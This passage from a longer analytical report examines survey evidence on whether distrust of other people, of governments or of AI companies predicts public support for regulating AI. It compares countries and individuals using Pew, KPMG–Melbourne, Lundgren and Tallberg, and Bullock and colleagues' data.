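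These results suggest that distrust of government should reduce support for regulation less than it reduces support for taxes. There is little other evidence. Fairbrother and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had compared high-trust and low-trust people's views on climate policies other than taxes, and both had mixed results.

Distrust of industry has the opposite effect. Bullock and colleagues cite the study of fossil-fuel limits mentioned earlier (Dietz and colleagues, 2007) and Harring's 2018 study of Sweden, which found that people who distrusted commercial actors were more supportive of punitive environmental policies.

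An earlier study, by Harring, in *Reward or Punish?* (2015), connects these findings to the argument of Aghion and colleagues. It draws on a 2010 survey in 30 countries that asked people to choose the best way of getting businesses, and then ordinary people, to protect the environment:

| Best approach | For businesses | For people and families |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy fines for those who damage the environment | 40% | 26% |
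| Tax rewards for those who protect it | 33% | 29% |
| More information and education | 27% | 45% |

Distrustful people were more likely to choose fines over tax rewards. In the question about ordinary people, each extra point of social trust on a five-point scale raised the odds of choosing tax rewards by 17%, and each extra point of political trust raised them by 6%. The pattern for businesses was similar. People in more corrupt countries were also more likely to choose fines. The odds of choosing tax rewards were more than five times as high at Finland's level of government quality as at Russia's, but only about two and a half times as high once Harring took trust into account, so distrust may explain part of the difference between countries.

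Harring's explanation is that people respond differently to cheating under fines than under subsidies. If companies ignore a fine, voters may ask for a heavier one, but nobody asks for a larger subsidy when companies cheat to get one.

Respondents had to choose between methods, so the survey can't show how much regulation they wanted. A distrustful person who picked fines might have preferred that the government do nothing. But the results do show that distrust of politicians can make people prefer a policy that punishes offenders to one that hands out rewards, so it need not turn them against coercion.

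### Comparing trust in companies with trust in the state

Testing the two accounts against each other requires data on how much the same people trust both companies and the state. Pitlik and Kouba (2014), in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?*, had such data for more than 100,000 people in 37 developed countries, surveyed between 1990 and 2008. They combined three of the survey questions that Aghion and colleagues had used, on government ownership, government responsibility and competition, into an index of support for intervention from 0 to 1. They measured trust in the state by averaging people's confidence in the civil service, the justice system, the government and parliament.

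Social trust had no detectable relationship with the index when Pitlik and Kouba left out trust in institutions. Trust in companies was clearly related to it, and people with complete confidence in major companies scored 0.093 lower than otherwise similar people with none. People with complete confidence in the state scored only 0.022 higher than those with none, a difference barely distinguishable from zero. The standardised coefficients were −0.12 for companies and +0.02 for the state. Czeglédi later argued that trust in companies and trust in government have unequal effects because people have a biased view of what intervention costs society.

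Social trust does make a difference once we know which institution a person trusts more. Someone who thinks that most people are decent might conclude that companies need little supervision, or she might conclude that officials will supervise them honestly. Pitlik and Kouba expected her to lean towards the first conclusion if she has more confidence in companies than in the state, and towards the second if she has less. Their estimate was:

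effect of social trust on support for intervention = −0.004 + 0.052 × (trust in the state − trust in companies)

They also estimated this for the narrower question about state control of firms that Pinotti had used. The table below turns both estimates around to show how much more intervention socially distrustful people want than trusting people with the same views of companies and the state:

| Trust in the state minus trust in companies | Difference on the intervention index | Difference on state control of firms |
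|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (more trust in companies) | +0.030 | +0.054 |
| 0 (equal trust) | +0.004 | +0.024 |
| +0.5 (more trust in the state) | −0.022 | −0.006 |

These differences are all small, and a gap of 0.5 between the two kinds of trust is unusually large. Still, the intervention index shows that socially distrustful people do not always want more intervention. Among people who trust the state much more than companies, they want less of it than socially trusting people do.

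Pitlik and Kouba confusingly conclude that general distrust raises support for intervention only among people who trust companies less than the state. Their estimates show the opposite when we compare distrustful people with trusting people, as the table does. The conclusion is reasonable as a comparison among distrustful people, since those who trust the state more do want more intervention.

The question about controlling firms is closer to regulation than the index is, and its results fit Aghion and colleagues' argument better. Socially distrustful people want more control unless their trust in the state exceeds their trust in companies by more than 0.4. Few people have a gap that large, which is more than a full step on the survey's four-step confidence scale.

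Averages may also hide disagreement among distrustful people. *Radical Distrust* (Pitlik and Rode, 2019) studied up to 190,000 people in 68 democracies and found that those with more social trust tended to hold more moderate views on government intervention. Some distrustful people may therefore want extensive state control while others want very little.

### What the two accounts predict for AI

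Here is what each account implies about support for AI regulation, treating trust in AI companies and trust in government as separate:

| | Trusts the government | Distrusts the government |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts AI companies | Economists: low support, because there is little harm to prevent. Political scientists: willing to accept rules, but not eager for them. | Economists: low support. Political scientists: low support. |
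| Distrusts AI companies | Economists: high support. Political scientists: high support. | Economists: high support, because even bad officials may prevent some harm. Political scientists: low support if the rules require a sacrifice. |

The main disagreement is about people who distrust both companies and the government. Pew Research Center's figures imply that at least 26% of Americans (59 + 67 − 100) lack confidence in both companies' use of AI and the government's ability to regulate it.

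Pitlik and Kouba's estimates support the economists' view. People with no confidence in the state or companies score only 0.022 lower on the intervention index than people who trust the state completely and companies not at all, and 0.071 higher than people who trust both completely. But the survey questions behind the index didn't mention what intervention would cost, and political scientists expect distrust of government to matter mainly when people notice a cost.

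Some AI rules seem to burden the public more than others. If the government makes companies test new models for dangerous abilities before release, the companies pay first. Users may later face higher prices or slower improvements, but these effects will be hard to see, as with efficiency standards for cars. A limit on more powerful future systems also takes away nothing that people use today. Distrust of government should do little to reduce support for either rule.

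Distrust of government should matter more for rules that ordinary users would notice, such as a tax on AI services, restrictions on a chatbot that people already use at work, or identity checks. Identity checks may cost no money, but people have to trust whoever collects the information.

A conservative who objects to regulation in general also sacrifices a principle by supporting mandatory safety tests, even if companies pay for all of them. If Rudolph and Evans's results apply to AI, trust in government should affect conservatives' support for such rules more than liberals'.

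People who distrust both may still trust a particular agency. Hetherington and Rudolph told Sides that Americans trusted the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Health and Human Services much more than "the government in Washington".

Most of the AI polls described earlier asked whether people wanted more regulation without saying what it would cost them. That wording makes it easy for someone who distrusts the government to say yes. A better test would ask people about the same rule at different costs, as Fairbrother and colleagues did with climate policies, and see whether those who distrust the government are the first to withdraw their support as the cost rises.

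## Do more distrustful countries want AI regulated more?

Aghion and colleagues found that countries where people distrust each other tend to regulate business more, and that their citizens want even more regulation. AI doesn't fit this pattern in surveys so far. People in Brazil and India, where most say that others can't be trusted, want AI regulated less than people in Germany and the UK do. This difference seems to have more to do with wealth than with trust, because among rich countries, support for regulating AI is about the same whether people trust each other or not.

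### Seven countries

In the survey by Lundgren and Tallberg described earlier, at least 2,000 adults in each of seven countries rated their agreement with the statement "AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings beside social trust figures from Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don’t around the world* (2025), which covered 25 countries but not China.

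| Country | Average support for regulating AI | Can most people be trusted? | National income | Gap from the UK among similar people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | (not surveyed) | Upper-middle | −0.30 |
| UK | 5.54 | Most say yes | High | 0 |
| US | 5.40 | Most say yes (55%) | High | −0.29 |
| Germany | 5.30 | Most say yes | High | −0.37 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Most say no | Upper-middle | −0.18 |
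| South Africa | 5.07 | Most say no | Upper-middle | −0.24 |
| India | 4.77 | Most say no | Lower-middle | −0.57 |

A rank correlation also runs from −1 to +1, but it compares only the countries' order on each measure. If distrustful countries wanted more regulation, the rank correlation between social trust and support for regulation would be negative.

For the six countries that Pew covered, we can work it out by hand. The UK, the US and Germany all have trusting majorities, so they share the first three places on social trust and each gets the average rank, 2. India and South Africa share the next two places (4.5 each). Brazil comes last (6), since it was among the four least trusting countries in Pew's survey. On support for regulation, the order is the UK, the US, Germany, Brazil, South Africa, India. The squared differences between the two sets of ranks add up to 8.5, and the standard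 formula gives:

1 − (6 × 8.5) ÷ (6 × (6² − 1)) ≈ 0.76

Correcting for the ties lowers this to 0.74. The more trusting countries want more regulation, which is the reverse of the economists' pattern.

China could change the result because it has the highest support. If China is the most trusting of the seven countries, the correlation rises to 0.84, and if it is the least trusting, the correlation falls to 0.06. The first placing is more realistic, since a clear majority of Chinese respondents in the latest World Values Survey said that most people can be trusted. The same survey also supports the UK's high position, since the UK ranks among the highest countries on this question, according to *UK public among most trusting in world* by the Policy Institute at King's College London. Even placing China last doesn't produce the negative correlation that the economists' account predicts.

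Still, six countries are too few to show much. Even if trust had nothing to do with support, the three trusting countries would rank highest in support about one time in 20. They are also the only three high-income countries in the table. Across its whole survey, Pew found that a median of 59% of people in high-income countries trusted others, compared with 27% in middle-income ones. So wealth could explain the entire pattern in these six countries.

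Trust in government matches support for regulation even less closely. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) asked people in 47 countries how much confidence they had in their government to develop and use AI in the public's interest. This is narrower than trust in government generally. China and India were among the most confident countries, yet they are at opposite ends of the table above. In the US, where at least half of people lacked confidence in the government, support for regulation was between the two.

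### Older populations and different answering habits

The last column of the table compares people who are alike in age, gender, education, income, occupation and knowledge of AI, and who have similar views on its risks, on politics, and on whether to trust technology companies and the government. Among such people, China drops from first place to fifth, while Brazil rises from fifth to second and South Africa from sixth to third. The rank correlation with social trust is now −0.06 without China, and between −0.19 and +0.08 with it. The reversed pattern therefore disappears, but the economists' pattern does not appear either.

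Support for regulation differs between countries partly because some have more of the kinds of people who support it everywhere. Support was 0.60 points higher among people over 65 than among otherwise similar people under 35. Only 9% of the Indian sample was 65 or older, compared with 26% of the German one. Support also rose with education and income.

The new order isn't reliable either, because the margins of error, roughly 0.15 to 0.25 of a point, are too large to rank the five countries between the UK and India with confidence. Lundgren and Tallberg's adjustment also holds trust in companies and in government constant. If social distrust makes people want regulation by making them suspicious of companies, this adjustment would hide some of the effect, although neither kind of trust was clearly linked to support in their data.

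People in different countries also use survey scales differently. Chinese respondents rated every regulatory proposal in the survey higher than others did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to answering habits. Chinese answers on whether AI requires regulation were unusually close together, with a standard deviation of 1.00, compared with 1.97 in India. Chinese respondents scored 0.30 lower on average than otherwise similar British respondents but had about 36% higher odds of choosing 5 or more, though the second estimate is imprecise. They seem to agree more often but less strongly, so which country appears to want more regulation depends on whether we compare average scores or the share of people who agree.

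Careless answers may also have lowered India's average, but they can't explain the whole gap with the UK. About 53% of Indian respondents failed an attention check, compared with 38% in the UK. Someone who answers at random will score 4 on average, which pulls a country's average down. If everyone who failed the check answered at random, the remaining Indian respondents would have averaged about 5.6 and the remaining British respondents about 6.5.

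### Forty-seven countries

Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in late 2024 and early 2025, and 70% said AI regulation was needed. The share ranged from 48% in India and 57% in the United Arab Emirates to 86% in Finland.

Finland is an awkward country for the economists' account, since it is one of the most trusting in the world. Rao, in *Believe A Dane, Not An Albanian*, reports that 68% of Finns said most people can be trusted, behind only Denmark and Norway among 90 economies. (The figures come from the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine the World Values Survey with its European counterpart.)

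One country is weak evidence, but the study covers enough countries to compare trusting and distrustful ones with similar incomes. The table below groups countries by their answers to Pew's question on social trust and gives the average share in each group who said AI regulation was needed. The shares are approximate because most come from a chart.

| Countries | Average share who say AI regulation is needed |
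|---|---|
| High income, at least half trust others: Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, UK, US | about 74% |
| High income, most distrust others: France, Greece, Hungary, Italy | about 74% |
| Middle income, most distrust others: Brazil, India, Mexico, South Africa, Turkey | about 64% |

Among rich countries, then, social trust makes no difference to average demand for regulation. Demand is lower in the middle-income countries, partly because of India. Without India, their average would be about 68%. The table leaves out Argentina and Nigeria, whose positions on the chart are hard to read, but even if 80% of people in both countries wanted regulation, the group's average would only reach about 68%.

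Aghion and colleagues also found that distrust did not go with more regulation of business in poor countries. They did find that it went with more regulation when they included richer countries, but for AI this pattern does not appear even with richer countries included.

The survey's wording probably understates how much regulation people in some countries want. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues had also surveyed in 2022, 71% of people wanted AI regulated in both years, yet the average answers were only 2.5 and 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. If 71% had agreed that regulation is needed, they would all have chosen at least 5, and the average could not have been below 3.8. These averages make sense only if people rated the opposite statement, that regulation is *not* needed, and the researchers counted those who disagreed as wanting regulation.

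This matters because some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. That habit raises a country's measured support for regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey and lowers it in this one. It may explain why China ranks first of seven countries in their survey but sixth of the same seven here, with about 64% of its respondents saying regulation is needed. India ranks last in both, so its low support is more likely to be real.

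### Distrust of technology companies

The economists' pattern does appear if we look at trust in companies instead of social trust. More than 90% of people in China, India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public's interest. In the first four, demand for regulation was below the overall average of 70%. Demand was above average in France, the UK, Sweden, the US, Denmark, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, where confidence ranged from 60% in France to 46% in New Zealand.

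Income is less of a problem when we compare only these eight countries. New Zealanders had the least confidence in technology companies, and about 81% of them wanted regulation, compared with about 71% of the French, who had the most confidence. But people in the UK were more confident than New Zealanders and about as likely to want regulation, so the relationship is loose.

The contrast with China, India, Egypt and Saudi Arabia is much larger, but some of it could come from how people tend to answer surveys. People who tend to agree and give positive answers would report high confidence in companies and also agree that regulation is not needed. A fairer test would include statements both for and against regulation, so that the tendency to agree cancelled out.

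### Confidence in the regulator

Political scientists would expect people to want more regulation where they think their government can do it well. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and 32% did not. A median of 53% trusted the EU to do so, 37% the US and 27% China. Trust in one's own country was highest in India (89%, including 71% who had a lot of trust) and lowest in Greece (22%).

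In Ipsos's spring 2025 survey of 30 countries, the US had the lowest share of respondents who trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, at 31%. According to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), the average was 54%, with Singapore highest at 81% and Indonesia at 76%. In Pew's survey, trust was lower in Greece than in the US, but Ipsos did not include Greece.

These differences in confidence are enormous, and we can compare them with the demand for regulation that Gillespie and colleagues found:

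| Country | Trust their own country or government to regulate AI | Say AI regulation is needed (approximate, except India) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 89% (Pew) | 48% |
| Singapore | 81% (Ipsos) | 69% |
| US | 31% (Ipsos) | 72% |
| Greece | 22% (Pew) | 71% |

Singaporeans are 50 percentage points more likely than Americans to trust their government on AI, but Singaporeans and Greeks both want regulation about as much as Americans do. Of the four countries, only India stands out, with high trust and low demand for regulation, the opposite of what political scientists would expect.

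That might be because most questions don't mention the downsides of regulation. *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), an Ipsos page on the same survey, reports that 79% of people thought companies should have to disclose when they use AI. Most people would give up nothing under such a rule. Distrust of government should matter more when people have to give something up.

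The polling company YouGov did mention a drawback of regulation when it surveyed people in 12 countries (English, Posthofen and colleagues, 2026). It asked whether it was more important that governments regulate effectively, "even if this slows down the development of AI", or that companies can develop AI freely, even if that means less regulation. In every country where it asked this, most people chose regulation. The table shows six of those countries, including the ones with the highest and lowest support for regulation. The last column, based on another question in the study, is the share who thought AI had a negative impact on society minus the share who thought its impact was positive.

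| Country | Prefer regulation | Prefer free development | Net view of AI's impact on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 78% | 8% | −23 |
| Australia | 76% | 10% | −10 |
| Spain | 73% | 16% | +20 |
| US | 71% | 14% | −23 |
| Germany | 59% | 19% | −5 |
| Romania | 55% | 20% | +17 |

In Pew's survey, Germans were among the most likely to trust their own country to regulate AI, at about two-thirds or more, and Americans were much less likely to trust theirs. Yet Germans were less willing than Americans to slow AI development for the sake of regulation. Australians were about as confident in their country as Germans were in theirs, but far more willing to accept slower development. So the political scientists' pattern doesn't appear among these countries even when the question includes a trade-off, though people may not see slower AI development as much of a sacrifice.

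Social trust doesn't explain these results either. Most people in Great Britain, Australia, Spain, the US and Germany trust others, but support for regulation varies by 19 points across these countries.

### Optimism about AI

People who expect AI to do more good than harm have less reason to want it regulated. This could explain why demand for regulation is lower in many poorer countries, where people are more enthusiastic about AI. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 84% of people in emerging economies accepted the use of AI, compared with 65% in advanced ones.

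In 19 of Pew's 25 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were also more likely to trust their country to regulate it. In Greece, the gap was 35 percentage points. Enthusiasm about AI may therefore explain both the high confidence in the regulator and the low demand for regulation in countries like India. Supporters of the governing party were also more confident in most of the countries, so some of the differences between countries may depend on how popular the government was at the time of the survey.

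But optimism alone doesn't explain support for regulation. Spain had the most favourable view of AI in YouGov's study, and 73% of Spaniards still put regulation first. People can think AI is good for society and want the government to make sure it stays good. Romania's view of AI was almost as favourable, but it had the lowest support for regulation of any country.

Findings about income within countries are also mixed. Gillespie and colleagues found that only 54% of people who described their income as high thought AI regulation was needed, compared with 72–75% of everyone else. Lundgren and Tallberg found the opposite. After adjusting for other characteristics, support was 0.62 of a point higher among people with high incomes than among those with low incomes. The two surveys measured income differently, and the reversed wording may also matter.

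The mix of respondents could also affect the comparison. Both surveys used online panels, which in poorer countries tend to reach younger, more urban and more educated people. Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerians in Gillespie and colleagues' survey were disproportionately urban and highly educated. If high earners are less keen on regulation, a panel with too many of them will make support in a poor country look lower than it is. Gillespie and colleagues found that differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education, but those controls don't account for income.

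### Political regimes

India, China, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates all had below-average demand for AI regulation in the 47-country survey, and none of them is a full democracy. In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) used the same survey to test whether a country's type of regime affects attitudes to AI. They compared each country's average answers with its score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 10.

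People in more democratic countries accepted AI less and thought it less trustworthy. Kiss and Rosa-García controlled for national income, education, age, gender and knowledge of AI, and found that democracy scores five points higher were associated with acceptance about 0.2 points lower and perceived trustworthiness about 0.3 points lower on their scales. The results were similar when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the recent AI boom, and when they left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt.

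Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who live with unexplained government decisions may get used to them, and may then be less bothered by unexplained decisions from a machine. Such people might want less regulation of AI, but Kiss and Rosa-García did not test this. A simpler explanation is that people in an autocracy avoid telling a pollster that their government needs to do more.

Lundgren and Tallberg found the highest support for regulating AI in China and the lowest in India. They classify both countries as autocracies, China as closed and India as electoral, so their data don't suggest a simple effect of regime type.

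### Existing rules

Demand may also be low where people think the government has already done enough. Gillespie and colleagues asked about this with four statements, for example that current law helps ensure the use of AI is safe:

| Country | Existing rules are adequate | AI regulation is needed (approximate, except India) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 73% | 48% |
| China | 69% | 64% |
| Brazil | 54% | 67% |
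| South Africa | 52% | 68% |
| Germany | 33% | 71% |
| UK | 33% | 80% |
| US | 29% | 72% |

Demand for regulation is lower in countries where more people think the existing rules are adequate (the rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.9). The countries where most people said there was already too much regulation of AI were India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which all rank near the bottom on demand for regulation.

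Generous answers would again push the two columns in opposite directions, so the true relationship is probably weaker. It may also be a poor guide to actual laws. Across the 47 countries, 83% of people did not know of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. Awareness was highest in China, at 49%, and lowest in the Czech Republic, at 5%, even though the EU's AI Act applies there.

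The EU AI Act provides a rough test of whether passing a law satisfies people. It entered into force in August 2024, a few months before the survey. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in countries under the Act were no more likely than people in other advanced economies to know about AI rules or to think them adequate. But the Act's first obligations did not apply until February 2025, after the survey ended, so people could not yet have seen it work.

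Belief that the rules are adequate may be a form of trust. Among individuals in the survey, it correlated with trust in AI (0.67) and with confidence in the organisations that develop and use it (0.51). Someone who knows of no AI law but trusts the people in charge may well say that the rules are adequate.

National averages can't show whether the people who distrust companies or governments are the ones who want more AI regulation. On a related subject, OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) found that optimism about governments' use of AI was more closely related to trust in public institutions among individuals than among countries.

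## Within a country, do distrustful people want more AI regulation?

In a 2023 American survey, people who distrusted AI companies were more in favour of slowing AI down than otherwise similar people, and people who doubted the government were less in favour. A larger survey across seven countries found neither pattern. The two surveys measured support for different things, which probably explains much of the conflict.

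### Slowing down and banning AI

Bullock and colleagues surveyed Americans between May and July 2023, with a sample matched to the census on age, gender, education, ethnicity, income and region. They measured trust in government with the three-part index described earlier. Their index of trust in companies also averages three answers: how far people trust companies as a part of AI systems, whether they think the creators of large language models put safety before profits, and whether they think an AI's creators can control all its present and future versions.

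They then measured support for slowing AI and support for bans, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The first scale combines responses to two statements about government regulation that slows development (one in favour, one against) and one about public campaigns to slow it. The second combines support for a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, a global ban on data centres large enough to train it, and a global ban on developing sentient AI. On average, Americans mildly favoured both slowing AI (4.79) and bans (4.71).

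The table shows the standardised coefficients, which compare people of the same age, gender, ethnicity, income, education, politics and exposure to AI:

| | Slowing AI | Slowing AI, among people who see equal risk | Banning some AI | Banning some AI, among people who see equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government (index) | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (not significant) |
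| Trust in AI itself | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | +0.49 | | +0.59 |

People who trust companies less are more supportive of slowing AI, by about 0.4 of a point for each standard deviation of trust. Lower trust in government goes with less support for slowing AI, and this relationship is almost as strong.

Trust in companies is much less strongly related to support for bans. The coefficient is only −0.11, and it disappears once perceived risk is held constant. People who want these bans seem to fear the technology regardless of who builds it.

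Perceived risk is the strongest predictor of both outcomes, and controlling for it shrinks nearly all the trust coefficients. Distrust may make people more afraid of AI, or fear of AI may make them distrust everyone involved with it. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Conservatives were slightly more supportive of bans than liberals, and no less supportive of slowing AI. So, at least in 2023, conservatives did not seem to think that limiting AI went against their principles. Rudolph and Evans had found that trust mattered more among conservatives in support for government spending, but Bullock and colleagues did not test whether the same was true for AI regulation.

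The survey is also old for this subject, having been run when ChatGPT had been available for less than a year and Joe Biden was president. Respondents rarely came across AI or news about it, averaging 1.4 on a scale from 0 (never) to 5 (daily). Americans now have far more experience on which to judge AI, and questions about trust in government now refer to a different administration.

### Why the raw correlations look different

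Support for slowing AI has a raw correlation of −0.28 with the single question about trust in governments and −0.05 with the index. Yet both measures have positive coefficients in the full analysis.

The main reason, as shown earlier for the single question, is that people who trust governments also tend to trust companies. Holding trust in companies constant brought that relationship to about zero. The index has a correlation of 0.50 with trust in companies, and the same formula gives:

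(−0.05 − (−0.41 × 0.50)) ÷ (1 − 0.50²) = 0.155 ÷ 0.75 ≈ +0.21

People who trust governments also tend to trust AI itself, and people who trust AI see less need to slow it down. With all three kinds of trust in the calculation, each raw correlation splits into three parts:

| | Single trust question | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government, with the other two held constant | +0.11 | +0.23 |
| Part due to also trusting companies | −0.16 | −0.14 |
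| Part due to also trusting AI | −0.23 | −0.14 |
| Raw correlation | −0.28 | −0.05 |

The top row nearly matches the coefficients of +0.09 and +0.23 that Bullock and colleagues found with all their control variables included. So differences in age, income or politics explain little of the change of sign.

Whether to hold trust in AI constant is debatable. If people trust AI more because they trust the government to control it, comparing only people who trust AI equally would hide one way that trust in government lowers demand for regulation.

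There is some evidence that people who trust their government are more comfortable with AI. In *Investigating User Acceptance of Autonomous Systems*, Pande and Taeihagh (2021) surveyed 500 people in Singapore about technologies such as driverless cars and service robots. People who trusted the government more were more willing to use them (a coefficient of 0.15). Fear of the technology had no clear effect. However, the researchers published a version of the study in 2024, and the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2025), where both work, describes perceived risk as a major deterrent in that version. *Governing AI in the EU* (2025) similarly found that Europeans' views of AI vary with their perceptions of the governments that regulate it.

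These studies measured attitudes to AI, not support for regulation, so they can't show whether people who are comfortable with AI want fewer rules. They do suggest some caution about the positive American coefficients. If we hold only trust in companies constant, Americans who trust governments more are no more or less in favour of slowing AI, and only the index still has a clearly positive relationship with trust in governments.

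### Trust in government or belief in its power?

The index gives a much larger coefficient than the single question because two of its three parts are about power. Americans rated governments much higher on those two parts (averaging 4.8 each) than on trust (3.1).

Since the index is a plain average, the published figures are enough to separate its parts. Taken together, the two answers about power have a correlation of about +0.07 with support for slowing AI, compared with −0.28 for trust. Putting both beliefs into one calculation with the other kinds of trust gives these approximate coefficients:

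| | Support for slowing AI |
|---|---|
| Belief that governments have the power to regulate AI | +0.20 |
| Trust in governments | +0.06 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.28 |
| Trust in AI itself | −0.35 |

Rounding in the published figures could change these numbers by a few hundredths, but the gap between the top two rows is much larger. Most of the apparent effect of trust in government therefore comes from beliefs about whether governments have the power to control AI. People who think no government can control it have little reason to ask for a law that slows it down.

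This fits the economists' argument better than it first appears. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, regulation by corrupt officials is worth having only because they still keep some harmful businesses out of the market. A voter who thinks officials are dishonest can still want regulation, but only if she believes they can stop some of those businesses.

The two accounts compared earlier disagree mainly about people who distrust both companies and the government. Bullock and colleagues' coefficients give a rough estimate of how much these people support slowing AI. The table shows predicted support among people whose trust in companies and in the government is one standard deviation above or below average, and whose trust in AI is average. The first number uses the index, and the number in brackets uses the single trust question.

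| | Trusts the government | Distrusts the government |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts AI companies | 4.7 (4.6) | 4.0 (4.3) |
| Distrusts AI companies | 5.6 (5.3) | 4.9 (5.0) |

Among people who distrust companies, those who also distrust the government support regulation less than those who trust the government, as political scientists would expect, but the gap is only about 0.3 points with the single question. People who distrust both still support regulation slightly more than people who trust both, as economists would expect.

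People who distrust both will usually distrust AI too. If their trust in AI is also one standard deviation below average, their predicted support rises to 5.4 (or 5.6 with the single question). These predictions assume that each kind of distrust has the same effect whatever else a person distrusts, an assumption the researchers did not test.

### A survey where trust hardly matters

Lundgren and Tallberg found much weaker relationships in their seven-country survey. People with high confidence in their government scored 0.12 points higher on "AI requires regulation" than otherwise similar people in the same country with low confidence, with a margin of error of about 0.15. For confidence in technology companies, the difference was 0.13, with a margin of about 0.16.

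Neither result is statistically significant, but the company result conflicts more with the American findings. If the high-trust and low-trust groups are about two standard deviations apart, Bullock and colleagues' results for the single trust question, with perceived risk held constant, would predict a difference of about +0.3 for government and −0.3 for companies. The predicted difference falls just within the margin of error for government but outside it for companies.

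Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a version of the analysis that simply compared people who agreed that AI requires regulation with everyone else. In that version, people with high confidence in technology companies had about 30% *higher* odds of agreeing, a statistically significant difference. The two surveys' results therefore conflict mostly on confidence in companies.

Different control variables can't explain the difference from the American survey. Even before any adjustment, agreement that AI requires regulation had a correlation of only 0.04 with confidence in technology companies and 0.06 with confidence in government. In the American survey, the unadjusted correlation for trust in companies was −0.41. The two kinds of confidence had a correlation of 0.44 with each other. From these three correlations, the two-predictor regression formula gives coefficients of about +0.02 for companies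 and +0.05 for government.

Careless answers are not enough to explain this result either. About 39% of Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents failed the attention check. Even if all of them had answered at random, a correlation of −0.41 among the other respondents would have shrunk to roughly −0.25, which would still have been easy to detect.

The answers about whether AI requires regulation varied slightly more than the American answers about slowing AI, with standard deviations of 1.63 and 1.56. This suggests that people disagreed enough for a link with trust to show up if there was one.

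A better explanation is that the two questions measure different things. In both surveys, people who distrusted institutions saw more risk in AI, and to a similar degree:

| Correlation | Bullock and colleagues | Lundgren and Tallberg |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government and perceived risk | −0.31 | −0.26 |
| Trust in companies and perceived risk | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Perceived risk and support for regulation | +0.60 | +0.11 |

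The surveys differ sharply only in the last row. Americans who feared AI wanted to slow it down, but people who feared AI were only a little more likely to agree that it requires regulation. Many enthusiasts also agreed. In Lundgren and Tallberg's adjusted results, people who saw AI as an opportunity scored 0.21 points higher than those who saw it as neither an opportunity nor a risk.

This makes sense if people mean different things by "regulation". Someone who trusts AI companies may welcome rules that settle who is liable for accidents or help good products spread. She loses nothing by agreeing that AI requires regulation, but she would lose something she wants if a law slowed development.

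Some people tend to agree with every statement, which complicated the comparisons between countries and could also be hiding a negative relationship here. Bullock and colleagues partly avoided this problem in their questions about slowing AI by including a statement against regulation.

Differences between countries might still explain the conflicting results. Americans made up only a seventh of Lundgren and Tallberg's sample, and the regression gives one average relationship for all seven countries, so distrust of companies might raise demand for regulation in the US while lowering it elsewhere. The two and a half years between the surveys may also matter. Asking the same people both questions, in several countries, would show how much of the conflict comes from the wording.

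### Evidence from Spain and Germany

Miranda Olivares, Plaza-Colodro and colleagues (2026), in *Citizens’ Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Spain*, surveyed 1,269 adults in April 2025 and asked how far they favoured regulating AI to prevent social, economic and ethical risks, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average answer was 6.9, and almost a third chose 10.

Neither satisfaction with the Spanish government nor trust in Spain's Congress was clearly related to the answers. But people with complete trust in the European Parliament scored about 1 point higher than otherwise similar people with none. Those who felt the EU fully shared their values scored about 1.5 points higher than those who felt it did not share them at all. Miranda Olivares and colleagues argue that Spaniards look to the EU because it wrote the AI Act.

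That would fit the idea that confidence in the regulator matters more than trust in government in general. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. People who trust one parliament usually trust the other, so it is hard to tell which kind of trust matters. The researchers had to drop trust in the European Commission from their analysis because it overlapped too closely with trust in the European Parliament.

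Spaniards who thought politicians were less competent wanted slightly more regulation, although the result was significant only at the 10% level. People who would rather have experts than the government make decisions also wanted more regulation, and the evidence for this is stronger. Someone can think politicians don't understand AI and still want it regulated, as long as other people write the rules.

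People who considered politicians competent were more likely to be neutral about regulating AI. Miranda Olivares and colleagues suggest that these people may think existing institutions are already coping.

The Spanish study did not include trust in companies, but a German one did. *Sustainability challenges of artificial intelligence and Citizens' regulatory preferences* (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2023) studied support for rules on AI's transparency and environmental impact. Germans who distrusted technology companies were less willing to rely on soft regulation, which depends more on voluntary compliance, but they did not want more hard regulation.

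This fits poorly with the economists' account, because people who think companies behave badly should want binding rules. Distrust of the state seems to have mattered more. Miranda Olivares and colleagues report that König and colleagues found that people with low trust in state institutions preferred soft regulation or none. They also describe a 2025 study by Cremaschi and colleagues, in which people with more trust in government, science and the media were more likely to accept regulation of AI in public life.

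Distrust of the state can increase support for regulation when the state itself uses AI. In a German survey about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, people who trusted law enforcement were less likely to want a ban. A ban would limit the government's power, so people who distrust the police have a direct reason to support one.

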